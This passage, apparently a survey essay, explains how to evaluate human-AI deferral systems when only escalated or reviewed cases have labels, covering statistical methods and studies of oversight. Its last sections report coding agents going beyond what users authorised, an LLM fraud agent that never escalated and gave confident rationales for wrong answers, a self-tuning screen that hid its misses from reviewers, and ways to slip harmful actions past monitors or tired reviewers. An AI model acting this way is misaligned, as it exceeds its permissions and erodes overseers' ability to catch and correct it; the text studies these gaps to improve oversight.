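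Any two of these equations give $a=1.25$ and $b=2.5$. The lender therefore approved 80% of the people who would repay and 40% of those who would default. Of all 3,000 applicants, 1,950 (65%) would repay, compared with 79% of approved applicants. This is again inverse probability weighting, but the propensity now depends on the outcome.

The shadow variable needs enough different values to determine the unknowns. For categorical variables, Chu and colleagues say it is enough for the shadow variable to have more possible values than the outcome, as in this example. Positivity is still necessary, even for applicants who would default.

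The lender can use data to test part of the assumption. If the third equation had disagreed with the other two, the lender would have known that connections were not a valid shadow variable, but agreement does not prove that they are. Suppose the lender did look at connections, approved 60%, 66% and 72% of the three groups, and had no private information about anyone. If the true repayment rates were 67%, 79% and 89%, the table would be exactly the same. All three equations would therefore still agree, even though the overall repayment rate would be 78% instead of 65%.

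In simulations with a valid shadow variable, Chu and colleagues compared their method with a standard one that assumes ignorability. With 2,000 cases and a numerical outcome, their method's typical error was 0.20 to 0.22, depending on the decision rule evaluated, while the standard method's was about 0.35. With 1,000 cases, the standard method was more accurate for two of the three rules because its estimates, though biased, varied much less.

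The researchers also applied the method to data on 42,777 customers of a company that lends to young professionals through a mobile app. They used the number of social connections as the shadow variable, after a statistical test found no significant evidence against it. Their rule had the highest estimated value of the four they compared. But nobody knew how the rejected applicants would have repaid, so the researchers calculated that value with their own estimator. The comparison therefore depends on the same assumption as the method.

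Chu and colleagues' method could apply to a log in which staff choose which of the model's answers to review, though the paper doesn't consider deferral to a human. Review takes the place of approval, and the outcome is whether the model was wrong. A confidence score that the staff can't see is a possible shadow variable, because it helps to predict errors but can't directly influence which answers they pick. The score would fail as a shadow variable if wrong answers with high scores looked more convincing than wrong answers with low scores, since staff would be less likely to pick them.

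## What can existing logs show about the value of deferring?

A team may want to use the logs of a deferral system already in use to judge the system's deferral rule before paying for new reviews. In the running example, the expert reviewed 1,000 of the 10,000 cases and found that the model was wrong on 400. The model's other 9,000 answers could all be right or all be wrong, so the labels alone are consistent with an overall error rate from 4% to 94%.

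These are worst-case bounds, the lowest and highest values that fit the data without any assumption about the missing outcomes. The gap between them equals the share of cases that nobody reviewed, so a longer log doesn't narrow it. Separating the cases by confidence level doesn't help either. The error rate for the 3,000 cases at the middle level could be anything from 0% to 100%, so leaving them to the model could cost anywhere from 0 to 30,000, while deferring them would cost 3,000.

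The log shows much more about the cases the system deferred. On those cases, the model would have made 400 errors costing 4,000, and the reviews cost 1,000, so deferral saved 3,000. To learn whether the system should defer more, the team needs either an assumption about the cases it did not defer or more information.

### Limiting how far the unreviewed cases can differ

Rambachan and colleagues narrow the bounds by limiting the difference between observed and missing outcomes. As before, let $s(x)$ be the share of cases with features $x$ that someone reviewed, $\mu_1(x)$ the error rate among them, and $\mu_0(x)$ the unknown error rate among the rest. With $\delta(x)=\mu_0(x)-\mu_1(x)$, the error rate for all such cases is

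$$\mu(x)=\mu_1(x)+\big(1-s(x)\big)\,\delta(x)$$

The analyst chooses a lower and an upper limit for $\delta(x)$. If both are zero, ignorability holds. If the limits allow every possible value, the analysis gives the worst-case bounds. An intermediate choice is to assume that unreviewed answers are at most twice as likely to be wrong as reviewed ones with the same features.

Take the variation on the running example in which staff pulled 200 of the 6,000 high-confidence answers and found 40 errors, a rate of 20%. With no assumption, the error rate at that level could be anywhere from 0.7% to 97.3%. Staff picked answers that looked odd, so the team might reasonably assume that the others are no more likely to be wrong. The upper bound then falls to 20%, which is still above the 10% at which deferral becomes worthwhile. To justify leaving this level to the model, the team would have to assume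 that the answers staff passed over are less than 48% as likely to be wrong as those they pulled. The log can't confirm this, but people who know how the staff work can at least argue about a number. (The true ratio in the example is about 7%.)

At the middle level positivity fails, so $\mu_1(x)$ is undefined and the ratio can't be applied. The team could use the low level's error rate as an upper bound by assuming that errors don't become more common as confidence rises. That puts the middle level's error rate between 0% and 40%, which doesn't settle whether to defer those cases.

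A proxy outcome, which is recorded for every case and tends to go with the missing outcome, can narrow the range further. For example, credit card default can be a proxy for mortgage default. Suppose the team runs a second model on every high-confidence case and uses disagreement between the models as a check for errors. This check is correct in 96% of the reviewed cases, and the models disagree in 3% of the unreviewed ones. If the check is also correct in 96% of the unreviewed cases, it is wrong in 4%. If those 4% are all missed errors, the error rate is 3% plus 4%, or 7%. If they instead consist of 3% false alarms and 1% missed errors, the error rate is 1%. Any rate in this range is low enough to leave the unreviewed cases to the model. However, the estimate assumes that the check works equally well on answers that staff found odd and answers that they didn't, which may not be true.

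Rambachan and colleagues applied their method to 372,346 personal-loan applications at Commonwealth Bank of Australia, about a third of which led to a loan. They compared a risk score based only on funded loans with one that allowed for the possibility that unfunded applicants were up to twice as likely to default as funded ones. If the bank lent only to the safest third, the two scores would lead to different decisions on 10.1% of all applications.

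They also asked whether a simple benchmark score was less accurate for people on lower incomes. Among funded loans, its mean squared error was 0.169 for applications below the median income and 0.136 for those above it. The bounds for the two groups overlap, leaving the gap in doubt, only if we allow that unfunded applicants could be at least 1.69 times as likely to default as funded ones with the same recorded features. Both errors are oddly large, since only 2% of funded loans defaulted and predicting 2% for every loan would give an error of about 0.02. The example is therefore better evidence about the method than about credit scores.

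### When a change is safe whatever the missing labels are

A team can sometimes prove that one rule is better than another even if it can't calculate either rule's error rate. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) show how to do this when an algorithm affects two groups. They measure accuracy by each group's error rate, and fairness by how similar the groups' shares of each decision are. A rule is on the frontier if no other rule does at least as well on all three measures and better on at least one. Only the two error rates depend on the missing outcomes.

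The method fills in each missing outcome with the value that would make the current rule's decision correct. This is the worst case for any competing rule, so a rule that outperforms the current one under this assumption would outperform it whatever the missing outcomes are.

Suppose an algorithm recommends detention for 100 defendants of a certain kind, but judges release 60 of them and 55 return to court. Changing the recommendation to release would correct 55 errors and add 5 among those 60. Even if all 40 detained defendants would have failed to appear, the change would add only 45 errors in total, for a net reduction of at least 10. If the judges had released only 40 defendants, the logs could not establish that the change reduces errors, even if all 40 had returned, because the other 60 might all have failed to appear. When all errors count equally, the logs can establish a reduction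 only if they show that the detention recommendation was wrong for more than half of the whole group.

When no single change is this clear-cut for both groups, the method weighs gains across different kinds of cases. If the current rule cannot be on the frontier, Liu and colleagues construct a single alternative rule that improves accuracy for both groups without increasing the disparity, whatever the missing outcomes are. This alternative also achieves the largest improvement that any rule can guarantee to both groups under those conditions. The paper is preliminary and does not yet apply the method to real data.

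The same reasoning works for deferral with unequal costs. When the current rule lets the model decide, a rule that defers instead compares worst if every unreviewed answer was right. In the running example, deferring a whole level is therefore certain to save money if the errors already found exceed 10% of all its cases. Suppose staff had reviewed 400 of the 3,000 middle-level answers and found 320 errors. That is 10.7% of the level, so the team should defer all such cases even if the other 2,600 answers were right. If staff had reviewed no middle-level answers, there would be no known errors, and the team could not tell from the logs whether deferring would save money. Liu and colleagues exclude such gaps by requiring that both outcome values be observed for every kind of case.

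### The effect on deferred cases

Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, treat deferral as a medical researcher would treat a drug. The "treatment" is sending a case to the human, and the outcome is whether the final answer is correct. Each case has two potential outcomes: $T(1)$ is 1 if the human's answer would be correct, and $T(0)$ is 1 if the model's would be. With $G=1$ for deferred cases, the average effect of deferral on them is

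$$\tau_{\text{ATD}}=\mathbb{E}\big[T(1)-T(0)\mid G=1\big]$$

If the team logs the model's answer to each deferred case and knows the true label, it can see whether the human and the model were each right. The effect of deferring on accuracy in these cases is the human's accuracy minus the model's, and calculating it requires no assumptions about the cases the model handled autonomously. In the running example, the expert is right on all 1,000 deferred cases and the model on 60% of them, so deferring raises accuracy on those cases by 40 percentage points.

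Researchers usually report instead how much more accurate the whole system is than the model alone. This equals the effect on deferred cases multiplied by the share deferred, or 40 × 0.1 = 4 points in the example. Both figures are useful, but one can rise while the other falls when a system defers more or less often.

Palomba and colleagues tested seven deferral methods on a synthetic dataset and four real ones: small photographs (CIFAR10H), galaxies, hate speech and chest X-rays. For each dataset, they looked most closely at the method with the highest accuracy. The table shows the effect per deferred case for three of the datasets. The last column multiplies this effect by the target deferral rate of 10%, so it is approximate.

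| Dataset | Effect if the human decides everything | Effect per case if the system defers 10% | Gain for the whole system if it defers 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 9.5 points | 41.7 points | about 4.2 points |
| Photographs | 1.9 points | 26.5 points | about 2.7 points |
| Hate speech | 1.9 points | 29.5 points | about 3.0 points |

On the photographs and hate speech, sending the human a well-chosen tenth of the cases improved accuracy more than sending all of them, because the human was worse than the model on many of the rest. On the synthetic data, deferring only a tenth achieved less than half of the possible gain, although its effect per case was the largest. On the galaxies, the estimated effect of deferring was negative when the model kept less than 70% of cases. At higher shares it was positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

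For the X-rays, the researchers also calculated the effect separately by sex. When the system deferred a fifth of cases, accuracy on deferred male patients rose by 26.2 points. The estimates for female patients were smaller and not statistically different from zero. The researchers conclude that deferral benefits men but not women, but the evidence is too weak to show this. The effect for women may be real but undetectable in a small sample, and showing that the sexes differ would require testing the difference itself.

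All these datasets include a true label that doesn't depend on the human in the experiment. Many logs contain only the expert's answer, and a team that treats it as the truth assumes the expert is always right. If the expert is wrong on 5% of cases independently of the model, as in the earlier example, the true effect of deferring is 35 points. The team would estimate 41 points, because the expert and the model disagree on 410 of 1,000 cases and the team would count every disagreement as a model error that the expert corrected. Even an expert who did worse than the model would seem to improve accuracy.

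### The effect at the threshold

Sometimes the log doesn't contain the model's answers to deferred cases. A vendor may refuse to share them, for example, or running the model may be expensive. Palomba and colleagues then use a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just on either side of a cutoff. Suppose a router gives each case a score $K$ and defers it if the score is at least $\kappa$. Cases just above and just below $\kappa$ are almost alike, except that the human decides the first and the model the second. If $T$ is 1 when the final answer is correct, the effect of deferral at the threshold is

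$$\tau_{\text{RD}}=\lim_{k\downarrow\kappa}\mathbb{E}[T\mid K=k]-\lim_{k\uparrow\kappa}\mathbb{E}[T\mid K=k]$$

If the human is right on 95% of the cases just above the threshold and the model is right on 85% of those just below, the effect of deferring at the threshold is 10 percentage points. Very few cases lie exactly at the threshold, so the researchers fit a separate line to the nearby cases on each side and measure the gap between the lines at the threshold.

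The design assumes continuity, meaning that neither the human's nor the model's expected accuracy would jump at the threshold. This assumption would fail if, for example, a bank used the same cutoff to ask customers for extra identification, because payments just above the cutoff would then differ from those just below it in more than who decided them. Analysts can find some violations in the data, but they can't use it to prove that the assumption holds.

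The estimate also applies only to cases near the deferral threshold. In the synthetic data, deferral reduced accuracy at the threshold by 35.6 points when the system deferred 80% of cases, and increased it by 48.5 points when the system deferred 40%. The negative effect indicates too much deferral and the positive effect too little. Overall accuracy was highest between these two rates, where the effect at the threshold was close to zero. A team that assumed the effect at one threshold held for other cases could be wrong about whether deferral helps or hurts in those cases. On the real datasets, most estimates were not statistically significant, partly because few test cases lay near each threshold.

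To compare the two sides of the threshold, the team has to know whether the human was right above it and whether the model was right below it. Under deferral-only feedback, the team doesn't observe the model's outcomes below the threshold, so it can't make the comparison. What the team logs about the deferred cases determines which effects it can still estimate.

| Log of deferred cases | Log of autonomous cases | What the team can estimate |
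|---|---|---|
| True label, human's answer, model's answer | Nothing | The effect on deferred cases, and the effect at the threshold from the deferred side |
| True label, human's answer | True label, model's answer | The effect at the threshold |
| True label, human's answer | Nothing | The human's accuracy on deferred cases |
| Human's answer, model's answer | Nothing | How often the two disagree |

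The first row describes the running example. Because the logs include the model's answers to deferred cases, the team can measure its accuracy near the threshold as well as on average. Suppose the router uses a continuous confidence score instead of three levels, and the model's accuracy on the 1,000 deferred cases rises steadily from 45% to 75% as confidence approaches the threshold. Its average accuracy is still 60%, but right at the threshold it is wrong 25% of the time. By continuity, it is also wrong about 25% of the time on cases just beyond the threshold. Deferring those cases would save about 1.5 each, so the team should defer slightly more.

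The log can't show how far the team should move the threshold, because that depends on accuracy in cases that nobody has reviewed. It is consistent with accuracy rising steadily from 75% to 95% across the next 3,000 cases, which would put the best threshold three-quarters of the way through them, where accuracy reaches 90%. It is also consistent with accuracy jumping to 95% shortly after the current threshold, in which case the team should hardly move it.

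### Predicting the answers that a model withheld

A related problem arises when a classifier refuses to answer some cases and nobody records what it would have said. In *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023) imagine a hospital choosing between two commercial systems for reading scans. The hospital has its own labelled scans, but each system returns no answer on some of them. The hospital may still need the hidden answers, because its radiologists might also be unable to decide on some of those scans, or might be biased in how they read them. The paper defines a classifier's counterfactual score as how well it would do if it had to answer every case.

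In one of the paper's examples, a classifier faces 100 cases, half easy and half hard. It gets every easy case right and would get 80% of the hard ones right, but it declines 80% of the hard ones at random. It answers 60 cases and gets 58 right, or about 97%. Its counterfactual accuracy, meaning its accuracy if it had answered all 100 cases, is 90%.

To estimate this figure, the researchers use a doubly robust estimator, which combines a prediction with a correction. Let $S_i$ be the classifier's score on case $i$. From the answered cases, the evaluator estimates the expected score $m(x)$ for a case with features $x$. From all the cases, answered and declined, the evaluator estimates the probability $a(x)$ that the classifier answers. The result is the average prediction over all $n$ cases plus a correction that uses only the answered ones:

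$$\frac1n\sum_{\text{all } i} m(x_i)\;+\;\frac1n\sum_{\text{answered } i}\frac{S_i-m(x_i)}{a(x_i)}$$

Suppose the evaluator wrongly predicts that the classifier would get 90% of the 50 hard cases right, or 45. The classifier answered 10 of them, so the prediction implies 9 right answers, but only 8 were right. Each answered case counts for five, so the correction subtracts 5 from 45 and gives the true number, 40. Now suppose the evaluator correctly predicts 80% but wrongly believes that the classifier answers a quarter of the hard cases. The prediction matches the 8 right answers, so the correction is zero whatever the weight, and the estimate is still 40. The estimate can still be right when either the prediction or the weight is wrong, as long as the other is right.

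An estimate that combines weighting and prediction is unreliable when both parts are seriously wrong. In a simulation with 2,000 cases, its 95% intervals missed the true value in 5% of runs, as they should, when both parts used flexible models. The intervals missed it in every run when both parts used simple linear models, which fitted neither. Weighting alone gave intervals about twice as wide, and intervals from prediction alone missed the true value in 91% of runs even with flexible models.

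The correction depends on the 10 hard cases that the classifier happened to answer. If the classifier declined every hard case under a fixed rule, the second sum would include none of them. The evaluator would have no answered hard cases to check the prediction against, and the classifier's true accuracy could be anywhere from 50% to 100%. The estimator therefore works only if the classifier abstains at random, with some chance of answering each kind of case.

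In one experiment, Choe and colleagues applied the method to fixed thresholds anyway. The two classifiers they compared declined below different confidence levels but used the same underlying model on CIFAR-100 images, so their counterfactual scores were identical. The 95% interval for the difference, −0.005 to 0.018, correctly included zero. The researchers explain that this was a coincidence, because the classifiers happened to decline similar images and to have similar hidden scores on them. The result alone would have given a team no reason to doubt the method.

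Under deferral-only feedback, the logs instead contain all the model's answers but lack labels for the autonomous cases. The same formula applies if the second sum covers the reviewed cases, $a(x)$ is the probability of review and $S_i$ records whether the model was right. But under a fixed threshold, autonomous cases have no chance of review, so the formula cannot correct for their missing labels. Palomba and colleagues consider random abstention impractical for deferral systems. Choe and colleagues suggest that auditors could require vendors to answer every kind of input with some small agreed probability. The equivalent in a deferral system would be to give every autonomous case a small known chance of review.

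### Experts who always agree

When an outcome is missing, the experts' decisions may hold information about it. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using the decision as the label where experts consistently agree, and they apply this idea to child-maltreatment hotlines. A worker decides whether a call needs investigation, and the record shows whether a child was in danger only for calls that were investigated. Each call normally reaches one worker, so agreement means that different workers treat similar calls alike.

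Suppose workers dismiss 990 of 1,000 similar calls and investigate 10, of which 3 turn out to be serious. Inverse probability weighting gives each investigated call a weight of 100, so it estimates 300 serious calls. If workers picked those 10 because the caller sounded frightened, 300 is far too high. Assuming that none of the 990 dismissed calls was serious gives an estimate of 3, which may be much closer to the truth.

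It may also be badly wrong. If workers shared a belief that children in wealthy families are safe, but 20% of the calls they dismissed about such families were serious, the record would look the same. A model trained on the workers' decisions would learn to dismiss these calls too, and a test against the same labels would count every dismissal as correct. Adding more workers with the same belief would make the agreement look more convincing. A proxy outcome from outside the hotline, such as a later hospital visit, could reveal the mistake.

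When experts consistently agree on a kind of deferred case, their decisions can be used in place of missing outcomes. For example, if analysts decline nearly every purchase of a certain kind, a team might treat all of those purchases as fraud. Experts don't review the cases the model decides alone. For those, the team could compare the model's answers with what analysts consistently decided on similar purchases before the model was introduced, when analysts decided every case. This assumes that the analysts were right and that fraud hasn't changed since.

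### Reviewers who differ in leniency

Disagreement among people can also be informative when some are more lenient than others. Contraction uses differences in leniency between judges to evaluate a rule that detains more people than the most lenient judge does. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2023) uses such differences to estimate outcomes for everyone, then trains a classifier on the estimates.

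Suppose two supervisors decide which of the model's answers an expert should check, and the system assigns 1,500 middle-level answers to each at random.

| | Strict supervisor | Lenient supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Answers assigned | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Sent for review | 450 (30%) | 150 (10%) |
| Errors found | 120 | 75 |
| Error rate among reviewed answers | 27% | 50% |
| Errors found as a share of all assigned answers | 8% | 5% |

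Both supervisors pick out answers that look wrong, so both error rates among reviewed answers are far above the true 15%. But the strict supervisor's 300 extra reviews found 45 extra errors, and 45 in 300 is 15%. Chen and colleagues express this as

$$P(\text{wrong}\mid x)=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(DY,Z\mid x)}{\operatorname{Cov}(D,Z\mid x)}$$

where $Z$ is a number that identifies the supervisor, $D$ is 1 if the answer went for review, and $Y$ is 1 if the review found an error. With two supervisors, the formula divides the difference in errors found by the difference in answers reviewed. It also works with more than two.

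The supervisor's identity serves as an instrumental variable, as the judge's did in the bail cases. In addition to random assignment and different review rates, an exact estimate requires that the difference between the supervisors' chances of reviewing an answer be unrelated to its chance of being wrong. Hidden signs of error may still influence both supervisors. The example meets this condition because the strict supervisor is 20 percentage points more likely to review an answer whether it is right or wrong. Chen and colleagues prove that the formula is correct exactly when this condition holds.

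They also consider the condition very strong. A strict supervisor may work further down the same list of suspicious answers, and the extra 300 answers reviewed would then contain more errors than a random 300. If 90 of those answers were wrong, the formula would give an error rate of 30%, twice the true rate.

Without that condition, random assignment still bounds the error rate. The strict supervisor found errors in 8% of all assigned answers and left 70% unreviewed, so the error rate is between 8% and 78%. The lenient supervisor's records allow 5% to 95%. Because assignment was random, both ranges describe the same kind of cases, and the true rate must lie in their overlap, 8% to 78%. The deferral threshold of 10% is just inside this range. If the strict supervisor had found 160 errors instead of 120, the lower bound would have been 10.7%, and the team could have concluded that it should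 defer the whole level.

A system with a single router has no supervisors to compare, but its logs may contain similar variation. Rambachan and colleagues mention the day of the week a patient arrives at a hospital as a possible instrument for medical testing. A fraud team might find that its router deferred middle-level purchases on quiet days, when analysts had spare time, and use those reviews to estimate the error rate at that level. This works only if purchases on quiet days are as hard for the model as those on busy days. If most quiet days fall at weekends and fraudsters behave differently then, the estimate may be wrong for the rest of the week.

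## What does oversight miss when it reviews only escalated cases?

In the running example, escalation caught 400 of the model's 970 errors, or 41%. The team knows only about those 400, which the expert found in escalated cases, so to a manager reporting how well human oversight works, escalation would appear to catch 100% of the model's errors.

This is a more extreme form of verification bias than the medical example, where doctors biopsied at least a few patients with negative results. Here nobody checks the cases the model handles alone, so the apparent detection rate is 100% for any router, even one that picks cases at random.

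If the team learns of some missed errors in other ways, the apparent catch rate falls but usually stays above the true rate. Suppose customers complain about 57 of the 570 missed errors. The team then knows of 457 errors, 400 of which it escalated, so escalation appears to catch 88%. If the team makes it easier to complain and learns of half the missed errors, the apparent rate falls to 58%, although oversight is no worse.

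### What reviews of escalated cases can show

The expert's reviews do show how often an escalation was warranted. The model was wrong in 400 of the 1,000 escalated cases, or 40%, well above the 10% at which a review is worthwhile. If the figure were 3%, the team would know it was wasting the expert's time. To make this estimate, the team needs only a reliable expert and a log of the model's answers to escalated cases.

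However, this figure often gets worse as oversight improves.

| Confidence levels escalated | Cases reviewed | Errors found | Escalations that were warranted | Share of all errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,000 | 400 | 40% | 41% |
| Low and middle | 4,000 | 850 | 21% | 88% |
| All | 10,000 | 970 | 10% | 100% |

Escalating the middle level as well is the best available rule, but a manager who saw only the share of escalations that were warranted would see it drop from 40% to 21% and might reverse the change. The manager could use the last column to correct the impression that the change made things worse, but calculating that column, like calculating the overall error rate, requires the number of missed errors.

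### Errors made with high confidence

When a router escalates only the model's low-confidence cases, it leaves behind the errors the model made with higher confidence, and reviewing the escalated cases more carefully can't catch them. Even the best rule leaves 120 errors at the high level.

It matters whether those 120 errors are scattered or concentrated. Suppose 100 of them are among 150 questions about a refund policy that recently changed. Reviewing all 150 would cost 150 and prevent errors costing 1,000, so the team should escalate all such questions. But the router never escalates them, so reviewers never see the pattern.

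*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (Sharma, 2026) reports a small experiment in which most errors were not escalated. A classifier scored simulated mobile-money transactions for fraud, and a language-model agent investigated some of those with scores between 0.2 and 0.8. The agent could look up the transaction details, the classifier's score, the accounts' other transfers and similar past transactions. It then had to answer "fraud", "not fraud" or "escalate" and write a rationale. The test used 60 transactions, half of them fraudulent.

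The agent was right in 39 cases, while treating every classifier score of at least 0.5 as fraud would have been right in 43. The agent never chose to escalate, even when its evidence conflicted. In one case, a fraudulent transaction had a score of 0.677, and the receiving account had already taken money from nine senders. The agent called the score the strongest evidence but answered "not fraud" because the transaction was closer to a legitimate past example than to a fraudulent one.

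After seeing the results, Sharma tried a rule that escalates a case when the agent contradicts the classifier and the classifier's score is at most 0.35 or at least 0.65. The rule escalated 2 of the 60 cases, and the agent was wrong in both. The agent was also wrong in 19 of the other 58 cases, so the rule caught only 2 of 21 errors, about 10%. Someone who reviewed only the two escalated cases would conclude that both escalations were warranted and that the rule had caught every known error.

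A broader escalation rule would not have helped much. The agent and the classifier disagreed in eight cases, and escalating all of them would have caught six of the agent's 21 errors. In the other 15, the agent and the classifier made the same mistake. Sharma notes that all of the agent's evidence came from the same classifier and features, so it had no independent way to find the classifier's errors. The agent's written explanations would not have helped a reviewer spot its errors either, because it gave a coherent rationale each time it replaced a correct decision with a wrong one.

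The study is exploratory. Sharma designed the rule after inspecting the same 60 cases, ran one model once, and used synthetic data with far more fraud than a real payment system would have. Two cases picked at random from the 60 would both have been agent errors 12% of the time. The results therefore show that a rule can look good when judged only by its escalations while missing most errors, but not how well this rule would work elsewhere.

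### When escalations become rarer

Suppose that after an update to the model in the running example, the router escalates 500 cases instead of 1,000. The expert again finds errors in 40% of them, or 200 cases. The table gives two possible explanations.

| | Before the update | Better model | Worse trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases escalated | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Errors the expert finds | 400 | 200 | 200 |
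| Missed errors | 570 | 580 | 770 |
| All model errors | 970 | 780 | 970 |
| Total cost | 6,700 | 6,300 | 8,200 |

In the "better model" column, the model has learned to answer half of the former low-confidence cases with 98% accuracy, and its confidence has risen accordingly. In the "worse trigger" column, the model reports higher confidence on half of those cases but is no more accurate, so 200 errors that the expert would have caught now get through. The expert's reviews are the same in both columns, so the team can't tell from them whether the update saved 400 or cost an extra 1,500. A rise in escalations is also ambiguous, because either the model has become worse or the trigger has become better at detecting the model's errors.

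A system that tunes itself to reduce the errors people can see may get worse at choosing which cases to escalate. Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, simulates this in a lender's compliance screen, which flags some alerts about clients and clears the rest. Analysts review every flagged alert but only 5% of the cleared ones. Midway through, the rules change (for example, negative press coverage alone no longer justifies a flag), and the old screen raises many false alarms. An automated procedure then proposes changes to the screen and adopts any that reduce the visible errors.

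At these review rates, a change that removed 100 false alarms but missed 1,000 more alerts that deserved a flag would look like an improvement, because the analysts would see 100 fewer false alarms and only about 50 of the new misses.

In the press-coverage scenario, the procedure reduced the false-alarm rate from 36.9% to 2.0%, the same rate as a correctly updated screen. But the share of alerts that it wrongly cleared rose from 1.8% to an average of 79.7%. Across all the scenarios, this share ended above 10% in 49 of 90 runs. It never ended above 10% when each change also had to pass a test on past cases with complete labels under the new rules. When the rule change only raised an ownership threshold, the changes that removed visible errors were usually the right ones, and the procedure did much less harm. The simulation used no language model, and the 5% review rate was an assumption,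 so the results don't show how often real systems fail like this.

Akhtyamov's benchmark also measures missed escalations without needing to know the correct answer to each case. Each simulated credit case needs evidence from several outside sources, and sometimes a source doesn't respond. If the evidence needed for the compliance decision is incomplete, the system should escalate. The silent-decision rate is the share of these cases that the system decides anyway.

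In the main run, 3,582 of 23,000 cases lacked the necessary evidence, and a system that ignored the gaps decided 55.1% of those cases. Adding a layer that checks and repairs decisions reduced that share to 6.5%. This result is weak evidence about real repair methods, since Akhtyamov fixed in advance how often the layer would detect an error (85%) and correct a detected error (92%).

A team that records which sources responded could calculate the silent-decision rate for its autonomous cases as well as its escalated ones. The rate is therefore one of the few measures of oversight that don't depend on which cases people reviewed. But it covers only cases where a written rule requires escalation. If all the sources respond and the model still draws the wrong conclusion, the error doesn't count as a silent decision.

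### What developers report about coding agents

Coding agents run commands, some of which can delete data or leak secrets. By default, they ask the user to approve such commands. Anthropic and OpenAI have both introduced modes in which a second model approves or blocks them instead, and both have published estimates of how often the second model misses dangerous ones.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that its classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic took these from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes actions that no one noticed, which may also be harder for the classifier to catch. With only 52 actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, even if they were a random sample.

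In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but confidently allowed the action because it mistook something else for the user's consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

The classifier works in two stages. The fast first stage missed 6.6% of the 52 actions and would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. The slower second stage re-examines whatever the first stage blocks. Adding it interrupts people less often, because needless blocks fell to 0.4%, but misses rose to 17%. A team that saw only the blocked actions would notice the drop in false alarms but not the rise in misses.

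Some actions, including file edits within the project, never reach the classifier. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test, reports a considerably higher miss rate, partly because of these edits. The test used deliberately ambiguous tasks, so its rate is not an estimate for ordinary use.

OpenAI's system has an even larger unreviewed group. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions by the company's agents. 9,280 of them ran without review inside a sandbox, an environment that limits what an agent can do. The reviewing model checked the other 720 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Someone reviewing only those three requests could judge whether the agent was right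 to stop, but not whether the reviewing model should have denied any of the 713 actions it approved.

OpenAI estimated misses with synthetic cases because its ordinary traffic contains too few dangerous actions. The reviewing model denied 90.3% of the synthetic cases in which an agent went too far. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intent could make a harmful request look harmless. More generally, every gap described here gets worse if the overseen system can influence what is escalated.

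Anthropic published further tests when it made its classifier the default for many users. In the main experiment, reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks. During each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

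| Test | Dangerous actions missed | Where the labels came from | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 52 real actions | 17% | An employee refused the action or someone flagged it later | Actions that nobody noticed |
| Anthropic, 1,000 attempted data leaks | 5.7% | Anthropic generated the attempts | Real actions and other kinds of harm |
| Anthropic, 1,053 planted commands | 11% | The researchers chose the commands | Harm that is less obvious |
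| Anthropic, synthetic attacks by Apollo Research | 7% after improvements | Apollo inserted the attacks into real coding sessions | Ordinary mistakes |
| Trębacz and colleagues, actions that go too far | 9.7% | OpenAI used synthetic cases | Actions inside the sandbox |

Planting dangerous actions avoids the problem of selective labels, because the researchers know the correct answer whether or not anyone objects. But the resulting miss rate applies only to actions like the planted ones. None of the tests shows how many dangerous actions get through in ordinary use, since that also depends on how often agents attempt them. A classifier that missed 10% of dangerous actions would let through 100 if agents attempted 1,000, and 1,000 if they attempted 10,000.

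Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had already flagged, using another model to grade the harm. It found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. These labels are selective because the comparison leaves out unflagged sessions. It could be misleading if the safety system was better at detecting harm in one kind of session than in the other.

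### The case for reviewing fewer cases

Asking people to check every action would remove the selection, but they may not check well. In the experiment with planted commands, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after at least 50 earlier requests. The classifier let through 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those 116. Adding the testers as a second check would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers weren't working on their own projects, though, and might have been more careful if they had been.

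Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models how this kind of fatigue affects the best escalation rate. A guard gives each of an agent's actions a risk score and escalates those above a threshold. The reviewer's reliability after $\ell$ reviews is

$$r(\ell)=\max\big(0.2,\;1-0.02\,\max(0,\ell-C)\big)$$

where $C$ is the number of reviews the person can do before getting tired. With $C=25$, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. Reliability then falls by 2 percentage points per review, until it reaches 20% after 65 reviews.

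Turan applied this to 125 actions, most of them difficult to judge. With $C=25$, the safest policy escalated 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when every action was escalated. With $C=50$, the safest policy escalated 72% and let 22% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39% when every action was escalated. Escalating too little lets dangerous actions run without review, while escalating too much tires the reviewer, who then approves them.

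An attacker could also exploit reviewer fatigue. In Turan's simulation, when the guard escalated 88% of routine actions, a malicious action that followed 50 harmless ones had a 40% chance of approval. When the guard escalated only 26% of routine actions, the reviewer caught the malicious action until about 100 harmless ones came before it.

These results depend on a fatigue curve that Turan assumed rather than measured, and one person decided which actions counted as dangerous. The experiment with paid testers supports the assumption that people get worse as requests accumulate, but even its early participants missed most of the dangerous commands. The model's assumption that a fresh reviewer is fully reliable is therefore optimistic, at least for routine approval requests.

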